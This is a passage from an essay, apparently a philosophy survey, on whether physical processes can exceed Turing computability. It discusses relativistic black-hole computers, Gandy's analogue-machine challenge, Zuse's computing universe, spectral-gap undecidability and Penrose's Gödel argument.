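In an unpublished manuscript of 1993, which Copeland and Shagrir quote at length, Gandy returned to the analogue machines he had excluded. A program can list, without repetition, the numbers of all the Turing machines that halt. A number's waiting time is its position on the list. Suppose an analogue machine is meant to determine which numbers below 10 are on the list, and the last of these to appear is in position 5,000. Anyone who knows that none of these numbers has a waiting time above 6,000 can run the program to position 6,000 and stop. Numbers below 10 that have not appeared by then never will, so the analogue machine is unnecessary.

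Gandy assumed that every analogue machine has a largest input it can accept. He claimed that nobody could design a machine that answers all such questions correctly, up to its largest input, without already knowing a bound on the waiting times. No general method can supply these bounds, since the longest waiting time eventually outgrows every computable function. He did not think he could prove the claim without severely restricting what counts as an analogue machine, and he offered it as a challenge.

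The physicist Tien Kieu took up the challenge in 2002 for a quantum computer he had proposed. His machine would have some chance of error, but he said the user could make this chance as small as desired. He also said the computation would output the bound on waiting times, so nobody would need to know it beforehand. The philosophers Amit Hagar and Alex Korolev criticized his proposal in papers from 2006 and 2007.

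One difficulty is that Kieu relied on the adiabatic theorem, which says that a quantum system stays in its lowest energy state if conditions change slowly enough. How slowly they must change depends on the gaps between the system's energy levels. Unless the user can tell when a run has been long enough, the unknown running time poses the same problem as Gandy's unknown bound. Copeland and Shagrir leave open whether any usable analogue machine could escape Gandy's argument. The relativistic machine is digital and needs no bound, because one of its computers goes through the whole list.

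### Falling into a rotating black hole

Whether nature permits a relativistic machine is a separate question. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest have worked out the most detailed design. Their chapter *Relativistic computation* (Andréka, Madarász and colleagues, 2017) begins with simpler designs that fail. In Pitowsky's original version, a programmer circles the Earth in a spaceship at speeds ever closer to that of light, so that only a finite time passes on board while a computer on Earth runs forever. The unlimited acceleration would kill the programmer. Even a programmer who survived it could never conclude that no signal was coming from Earth, because no moment on board comes after the computer's whole run.

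A non-rotating black hole is no better. Clocks run slower near it, so a programmer who hovered lower and lower would see the computer far above speed up without limit, but the force needed to hover would also grow without limit. If the programmer falls freely instead, some of the computer's signals arrive too late.

A slowly rotating black hole, called a Kerr black hole, has a second horizon inside the first. Its rotation produces an effect like centrifugal force, which slows the programmer's fall without rockets. Every signal the computer sends can then reach the programmer before the programmer crosses the inner horizon. Andréka and colleagues suggest, for example, that the computer stay on Earth, search the theorems of standard set theory for a contradiction, and send a signal only if it finds one. A programmer who passes the inner horizon without receiving a signal knows that set theory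 is consistent.

Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that relativistic computers "come close" to being physically realistic. Earman and Norton had already raised the main objection in *Forever is a Day* (1993). They examined whether the observer could learn the result, and concluded that the answer depends on unsolved problems about singularities and cosmic censorship. The relevant form of cosmic censorship is Penrose's conjecture that breakdowns of determinism in general relativity, like the one inside a Kerr black hole, disappear under small disturbances.

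The blue shift endangers the observer. If a lamp on Earth flashes once a second forever, the falling observer sees all the flashes within a finite time, so they arrive closer and closer together without limit. The waves of light do too, which gives the light a higher frequency and more energy. The halting machine sends at most one signal, but nobody knows in advance how late it will be, and all the starlight and other radiation that falls into the hole undergoes the same shift.

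This problem is hard to avoid. According to *Analog regular black holes and black hole mimickers for surface-gravity waves* (2026), the unlimited blue shift arises because the entire history of the outside world lies in the past of the inner horizon. The relativistic machine depends on that feature. Finding a black hole with nothing falling into it would not help. *The Quantum Boundary of Black Hole Interiors* (2026) points out that the collapse that forms a hole leaves radiation behind, some of which scatters back inside, and that quantum effects add more streams of energy at the inner horizon.

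*Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i₊* (Gurriaran, March 2026) gave the first proof, without assuming any symmetry, that an inner horizon is unstable under the full Einstein equations. The proof covers part of the horizon and assumes that disturbances near the outer horizon die away at a particular rate. Under that assumption, curvature grows without limit at the inner horizon while oscillating violently. The geometry remains continuous there, so the theorem does not by itself show that an observer would be torn apart. It does mean that the smooth passage in the Budapest design is a feature of an undisturbed Kerr black hole, not a realistic one.

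Copeland and Shagrir's claim about determinism faces a problem even if the black hole is undisturbed. Gurriaran explains that earlier conditions do not determine what happens to an observer beyond the inner horizon, because infinitely many continuations of spacetime satisfy Einstein's equations. The observer must reach that horizon to conclude that no signal is coming, because until then a signal from the rest of the computer's run could still arrive. So the claim that the initial state determines the final 0 assumes that nothing from beyond the horizon disturbs the output cell. Copeland and Shagrir could instead use another sense of "deterministic" that they mention, in which a system is deterministic if its laws contain no random element.

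Some physicists have looked for black holes without the instability. Gao and Saken (2025), in *Black holes of multiple horizons without mass inflation*, construct holes whose inner horizons coincide exactly, which stops disturbances from growing exponentially. These holes require both that exact coincidence and a nonstandard form of electromagnetism. *Quantum Suppression of Mass Inflation in Reissner-Nordström Interiors via Wheeler-DeWitt Equation* (2025) suggests that quantum gravity may remove the instability in charged holes, and leaves open whether this extends to rotating ones. But quantum gravity would do so by removing the interior, where the observer was to learn the answer.

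The most direct recent objection to the machine concerns the computer outside the black hole. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, note that black holes slowly evaporate, whereas the machine needs one that lasts forever. Surrounding the hole with radiation at the hole's temperature could keep it from evaporating. But the computer would then sit in that radiation forever, and a sufficiently energetic particle would almost certainly destroy it eventually.

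The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand. If that energy is 100 times the typical energy of the radiation, the lifetime is on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, in suitable units of time. This is enormous but finite, and a finite run cannot show that a program never halts. The estimate assumes that one destructive collision ends the computation, so it does not cover a computer that other machines could rebuild. Borsten and Kim also rely on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, both to exclude black holes that never evaporate and to argue that nothing can cross the inner horizon.

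If they are right, the relativistic machine is not physical in the sense that Copeland and colleagues use, so it does not refute the modest thesis. This would do little to support Gandy's argument, because the machine would be stopped by quantum radiation, which plays no part in that argument.

### Piccinini's usability constraint

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends the modest thesis without relying on a theory of quantum gravity. He counts a physical process as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function. The process must run without ingenuity, work for different inputs without redesign, and give correct results when it gives any. It must also be executable, which means, among other things, that the user can read the result, repeat the process and build the device.

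The relativistic machine may not meet several of these conditions. The blue shift may prevent the observer from reading the result. The process is also hard to repeat, since the observer cannot return to Earth. Andréka and colleagues suggest that the programmer could escape into a new region of the universe and start again there, but this too depends on a smooth interior. Piccinini concludes that nobody has shown the proposed counterexamples to be usable. That is a good reason not to abandon the modest thesis, but it doesn't establish that the thesis is true. Copeland and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled.

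In *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, Schmitz objects that the requirement to build the device is circular. To know which computers people could build, we must already know which physical processes they can carry out, which is what we wanted to find out. Schmitz thinks Piccinini tacitly allows only building methods that a Turing machine could follow, and considers this a sensible starting point, but warns that it may make the modest thesis look more probable than it is.

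The objection has little force against the relativistic machine. Both of its computers are ordinary ones that people could build, and the black hole might exist in nature. The doubt is whether the outside computer could run forever and whether anyone could survive to read the answer.

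## Zuse's universe and Penrose's brain, from 1998 to now

Gandy's thesis is about machines, whereas Konrad Zuse and Roger Penrose made claims about natural systems. Zuse, who built the first working general-purpose program-controlled digital computer in Berlin in 1941, proposed that the universe is a digital computer. Penrose, a British mathematician, holds that the human brain does something no Turing machine can do.

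### A universe made of cells

Zuse proposed in *Rechnender Raum* ("Space Computes", 1969) that the universe is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life. Some patterns in Life hold together and move across the grid, although the rules apply only to single cells and their neighbors. Zuse thought the right rules would produce patterns with the properties of real particles, and he called these patterns *Digital-Teilchen*, or digital particles. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft later called Life "the perfect example of a toy universe". Deutsch and the physicist Seth Lloyd have suggested that the universe is a quantum computer instead.

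Copeland and colleagues raise three problems for Zuse's thesis. The reduction problem is to show that all known physical phenomena could emerge from one computation. The evidence problem is to find experimental evidence that this computation exists. The implementation problem is to explain what hardware carries it out. This last problem would remain even if physicists found the right rules.

Every computation needs a medium, such as the electrical activity in a laptop's chips or the plastic counters on a Go board that Conway used for Life. The medium must exist independently of the computation. A large enough pattern in Life can run a copy of Life inside itself, but no pattern can supply the counters that the game on the board needs. If Zuse is right, electrons, silicon and everything else in present physics are patterns in the universe's computation, so none of them can be its hardware.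 Copeland and colleagues consider four possible solutions to this problem.

A defender could posit hardware of some unknown kind, such as ectoplasm, the mind of God, or another computation with hardware of its own. Nothing rules these out, but the only reason to believe in them is that the computation needs something to run on. The physicist Max Tegmark avoids inventing a new kind of thing by using mathematical objects, which some philosophers already accept. He proposes that the physical universe is the output of an abstract universal Turing machine with random input. Copeland and colleagues object that hardware must change as a computation proceeds, and mathematical objects never do. Tegmark could reply that time exists only in the universe that the machine outputs. But then a computation would no longer be a process, and it would be unclear what calling the universe a computer adds to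 saying that mathematics describes it.

Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for making predictions and don't ask whether it is true. Ernst Mach took this view of atoms in the nineteenth century. If the universe's computation is a useful fiction, its hardware can be fictional too. But calling the computation a fiction gives up Zuse's thesis, which is a claim about what the universe really is, and no one has shown that the fiction is useful.

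On Zuse's thesis, observers cannot be the hardware, because they are physical parts of the universe and the computation produces them. John Wheeler's doctrine of "it from bit" suggests that they could be, since it holds that physical reality arises from yes-or-no questions and the answers that observers register. A computation can depend on a mind, as it would if someone played Life without a board by remembering which cells are on, but that person would still be part of the universe that the computation produces.

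The remaining option is humility, the view that something implements the computation but we can never know what. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell took a similar view of matter, holding that we can learn its structure through science but not its inner nature. Copeland and colleagues reply that choosing this option means admitting defeat.

Humility is a better answer than Copeland and colleagues allow. Physicists don't say what a quantum field is made of, and nobody rejects quantum field theory for that reason, because its predictions are so good. If a cellular automaton reproduced known physics and made new predictions that experiments confirmed, we should accept its cells without knowing what they are made of. The implementation problem is serious mainly because nobody has solved the other two problems. Copeland and colleagues come close to saying this when they mention a view, based on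 work by Daniel Dennett and David Wallace, that we should count the computation as real if the theory proves useful enough.

Copeland and colleagues have given different verdicts on Zuse's thesis. In the abstract of their 2018 chapter they call it "plain false", but in the chapter itself they say their considerations "are not intended to refute" it. A year earlier, in *Is the whole universe a computer?* (2017), they called the question "wide open". Their argument supports the earlier verdict, because it shows there is no good reason yet to believe the thesis but provides no evidence that the universe is not a computer.

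### A computable universe with an uncomputable brain

Zuse's and Penrose's theses cannot both be true if the cellular automaton starts in a computable state. On Zuse's thesis, a brain would be a pattern of cells. A Turing machine could work out what the brain does in the first million ticks by starting from the initial state and applying the rules a million times to every cell that could affect it. The starting state matters because an infinite grid could begin with the values of the halting function written along one row. A brain could then read them, like the two machines with a shared tape.

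Both theses may also be false. The universe might not be a digital computer, perhaps because its quantities vary continuously, and a Turing machine could still calculate everything in it, including brains, to any chosen accuracy. An argument against Zuse's thesis therefore doesn't necessarily support Penrose's. But discovering an uncomputable physical process would count against Zuse's thesis and make Penrose's more plausible, even if the process had nothing to do with brains.

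### Looking for uncomputability in physics

Pour-El and Richards's theorem of 1981 bears on the bold thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. The simplest case is a wave that starts at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a center. If the wave travels at speed 1, its height at the center at time t is

f(t) + t · f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. The later height depends on the initial slope as well as the initial height. A function can be computable while its slope is not, because extremely narrow ripples can make a curve steep while hardly changing its height. In that case no Turing machine can calculate the height at the center as time passes.

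If the initial slope is computable too, so is the result. The example therefore needs a starting wave whose ripples already hold uncomputable information, and nobody knows whether such a wave can exist in nature. Borsten and Kim point out that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, and that some may be true and others false. The theorem is about the classical theory of waves, which is least reliable at the very small scales where these ripples matter.

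Randomness might be a simpler exception. As Copeland and Shagrir note, Church showed that infinite random sequences of 0s and 1s are uncomputable, so a system that could produce random digits forever would have uncomputable behavior. This would not help Penrose much, since he needs a process that helps mathematicians recognize truths.

The most striking results from quantum physics concern the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the sample is, and gapless if the possible energies form a continuous range just above the lowest. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of how neighboring particles interact and correctly determine in every case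 whether the material is gapped or gapless.

They designed interactions for a two-dimensional lattice so that its lowest energy state encodes the run of a universal Turing machine. Whether the machine halts affects the lattice's energy, which determines whether there is a gap. An algorithm for finding gaps would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem holds even if the gap is guaranteed to be either 1 or absent, so the difficulty does not come from gaps too small to detect.

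This result bears only on the super-bold thesis, which covers every question about a system's behavior. A Turing machine can calculate the energies of any finite lattice to any chosen accuracy. The undecidable question concerns what happens as the lattice grows without limit. A lattice may appear gapless at every size checked so far and become gapped at a larger size, and no algorithm can determine in general the size at which this happens.

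The theorem also does not show that any real material exceeds Turing computability. Real samples are finite, and Cubitt and his coauthors admitted that their model was highly artificial. It is also unclear whether the problem stays undecidable if each particle has only a realistic number of possible states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cubitt and other colleagues have since extended the result to one-dimensional chains and to phase diagrams, which map how a material's state depends on quantities such as interaction strength. But *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behavior is unstable in one dimension, which makes a real material less likely to show it.

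Copeland (2017) argued in *Physical Uncomputability* that physics might be uncomputable even if the universe is finite. The spectral gap supports this only for a universe that is finite at each time but keeps growing. If there were a largest possible lattice, a Turing machine could check every size, because there would be only finitely many.

Undecidable questions of this kind are common. In *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013), Lloyd explains that they arise in any physical system capable of universal computation, and that even quite simple systems are capable of it. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a particle bouncing off rigid walls can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can always answer Pitowsky's question of whether its path is periodic. But one can calculate the particle's path from one bounce to the next, so this result too affects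 only the super-bold thesis.

In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir (2020) conclude that the modest, bold and super-bold theses are all open empirical hypotheses. The modest and bold theses do seem to be open, as does the super-bold thesis if it is restricted to realistic systems, which excludes machines with an endless tape.

### Could an undecidable universe be a simulation?

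*Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) extends the spectral gap result to gravity, using a proposed equivalence between certain quantum theories and theories of gravity in a space with one more dimension. Results like these have led Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) to argue, in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, for the much stronger conclusion that the universe cannot be a simulation.

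Faizal and colleagues assume that a computable theory of quantum gravity would consist of finitely many consistent axioms and mechanical rules of inference, and could express arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in the language of such a theory cannot be proved within it. They take some of these statements to be physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of black holes. They conclude that a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic part that certifies the truths that cannot be proved from its axioms. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave this part out.

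Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses what a theory can prove with what its rules can produce. No algorithm can decide for every pattern in Life whether it will eventually settle down, but the rules produce each new state without that answer. Undecidability would rule out a simulation only if the next state of some physical process depended on the answer to an undecidable question.

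This reply seems right, and it protects Zuse's thesis from every undecidability result of this kind. But Redden is wrong to cite the Church-Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that a hypercomputer is physically possible, since that thesis is only about human calculation.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and Penrose that human understanding reaches truths no algorithm can prove.

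### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose thinks the brain's uncomputable action is the key to consciousness. He expects its explanation to come from a future physics that goes beyond current quantum mechanics. His evidence for the thesis comes mainly from logic, and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) includes a version that resembles the proof of the halting theorem:

1. Suppose mathematicians use an algorithm A to establish that programs never stop. Given a program number q and an input n, A stops only if program q never stops on input n. Suppose also that they know A is sound, meaning that it never makes a mistake.
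2. Running A on the pair (n, n) requires only the number n, so some program on the list does exactly this. Call it program k.
3. Running program k on input k is therefore the same as running A on (k, k).
4. If this run stopped, then program k would never stop on input k, because A is sound. That is a contradiction, so the run never stops.
5. The mathematicians now know that program k never stops on input k. But A never stops on (k, k), so it cannot establish this.

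Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find mathematical truths. The word "knowably" is essential, because they could not reach step 5 if they were using an algorithm without knowing it was sound.

The logician Emil Post anticipated this kind of argument in 1921, and Lucas made it famous in 1961. Gödel was more cautious, saying in a 1951 lecture that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle. He ruled out the second possibility by relying on Hilbert's conviction that the mind can in principle answer every mathematical question. Copeland and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish this.

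### The oracle reply

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998), Copeland pointed out that Penrose's argument proves far more than he wanted. A first-order oracle machine has access to the halting function. Programs for such machines can also be numbered, so the same five steps show that mathematicians do not use any knowably sound procedure for these machines either. The steps also work for second-order machines and every higher order, so if the argument shows that the mind is not a Turing machine, it also shows that the mind is not an oracle machine of any order.

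Penrose had noticed this in 1994 and found it alarming. He suggested that the physics of the mind need not be even as powerful as a first-order oracle machine, and might just be different from oracle machines of any order. Copeland interprets this using degrees, which measure how hard problems are. Problems that a Turing machine can solve have degree 0, and the halting problem has degree 1. Richard Friedberg proved in 1957 that some problems lie in between. They are too hard for any Turing machine, but an oracle for one of them would not be enough to solve the halting problem. On Copeland's interpretation, the physics of the mind might be exactly as hard as one of these problems.

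Copeland accepts that this position is coherent and may even be true, but it doesn't rescue the argument. The programs of all the machines that have an oracle for a given intermediate problem can be numbered too, and no machine in this class can compute the halting function for the class. The five steps therefore rule out every knowably sound procedure that these machines can carry out, whichever intermediate problem is chosen. Copeland and colleagues say that the same reasoning applies to the "cautious oracles" that Penrose introduced in 2016.

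They call the result a reduction to absurdity, but it isn't a contradiction, because a mind could in principle surpass every oracle machine. Lucas and Gödel accepted similar conclusions. Lucas wrote that "no scientific enquiry can ever exhaust" the human mind, and Gödel thought the brain was "a computing machine connected with a spirit". The difficulty is specific to Penrose, who wants a physical account of consciousness but relies on an argument that seems to rule out every mechanism one could propose.

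Penrose could reply that the brain carries out an oracle procedure that nobody can know to be sound. But it could just as well carry out an ordinary algorithm that nobody can know to be sound, so by replying this way he would also give up his case against Turing machines.

The oracle reply refutes Penrose's argument but not his thesis that no Turing machine can simulate the brain's action. Copeland and colleagues call the thesis a serious empirical hypothesis with "not a shred of empirical evidence". They add that it might be consistent even with current quantum mechanics, as the spectral gap result "tends to indicate". That result gives the thesis little support, because a brain is a finite system and a Turing machine can simulate every finite lattice in the spectral gap proof.

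### Wide mechanism and Turing's doubts

Copeland agrees with Penrose on one point, that the brain might do something uncomputable. In his 1998 paper he lists three views that philosophers usually consider: the brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine; it is not a computer, but a Turing machine can simulate it, as one might simulate a hurricane; or no computing machine can simulate all of its cognitive activity. He adds that the brain might be an oracle machine, or something that an oracle machine could simulate but a Turing machine could not. He later gave the name "wide mechanism" to the general view that the mind is a machine, but possibly one that no Turing machine can simulate. Narrow mechanists hold that a Turing machine can simulate the mind.

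Copeland thinks many philosophers have overlooked wide mechanism because they misread the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher John Searle, for example, argued in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and therefore the brain. But an oracle machine also works in precisely described steps, and no Turing machine can simulate it. Copeland calls this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. Another of his examples, given in a 2013 essay on the site of IEET, a technology think tank, is Dennett's claim that Turing had proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any computer of any design can.

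Searle's best-known argument does not rule out an oracle machine either. He imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by carrying out every step of a program by hand, without understanding the language. No one could carry out an oracle's step by hand, so the thought experiment does not apply to a program that includes such a step.

These replies show that wide mechanism is possible, but nobody has found a physical process that could act as an oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Jon Doyle suggested that the process by which a molecule or another quantum system settles into equilibrium might be one. This happens reliably and without intelligence, so he thought it could count as a basic step of computation, perhaps one that goes beyond what Turing machines can do. Even Martin Davis, a leading critic of hypercomputation, asked whether we can "utterly exclude" the physical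 realization of an uncomputable quantity, according to *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work.

Penrose gave the name "Turing's thesis" to the claim that a Turing machine could reproduce all physical action, including the brain's. He thought Turing probably believed it. Copeland and colleagues reply that Turing never endorsed it. In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Turing said that a computer could imitate the brain only if calculation could in principle predict the brain's behavior. He mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible. So Turing knew that the brain's behavior might be unpredictable even in principle, though the lecture doesn't show that he thought it was.

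Turing also answered the argument from Gödel, which he called the Mathematical Objection. He observed in 1948 that the theorems limit only machines that are never allowed to make a mistake, while human intelligence seems to find "methods of ever-increasing power". In 2013 Copeland and Shagrir attributed to him a "multi-machine theory" of the mind, in which a mathematician becomes a different Turing machine by learning new methods. Gödel's theorem shows that each machine misses some truth, but a mathematician who comes to see that truth has by then become a more powerful machine.

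This works only if no single Turing machine governs the whole sequence. If a computable rule determined how each machine changes into the next, one Turing machine could simulate the mathematician's entire development, and the argument from Gödel would apply to that machine, provided someone could know it was sound. The changes might instead depend on chance or on other people. Turing recommended in 1950 that a learning machine include a random element.
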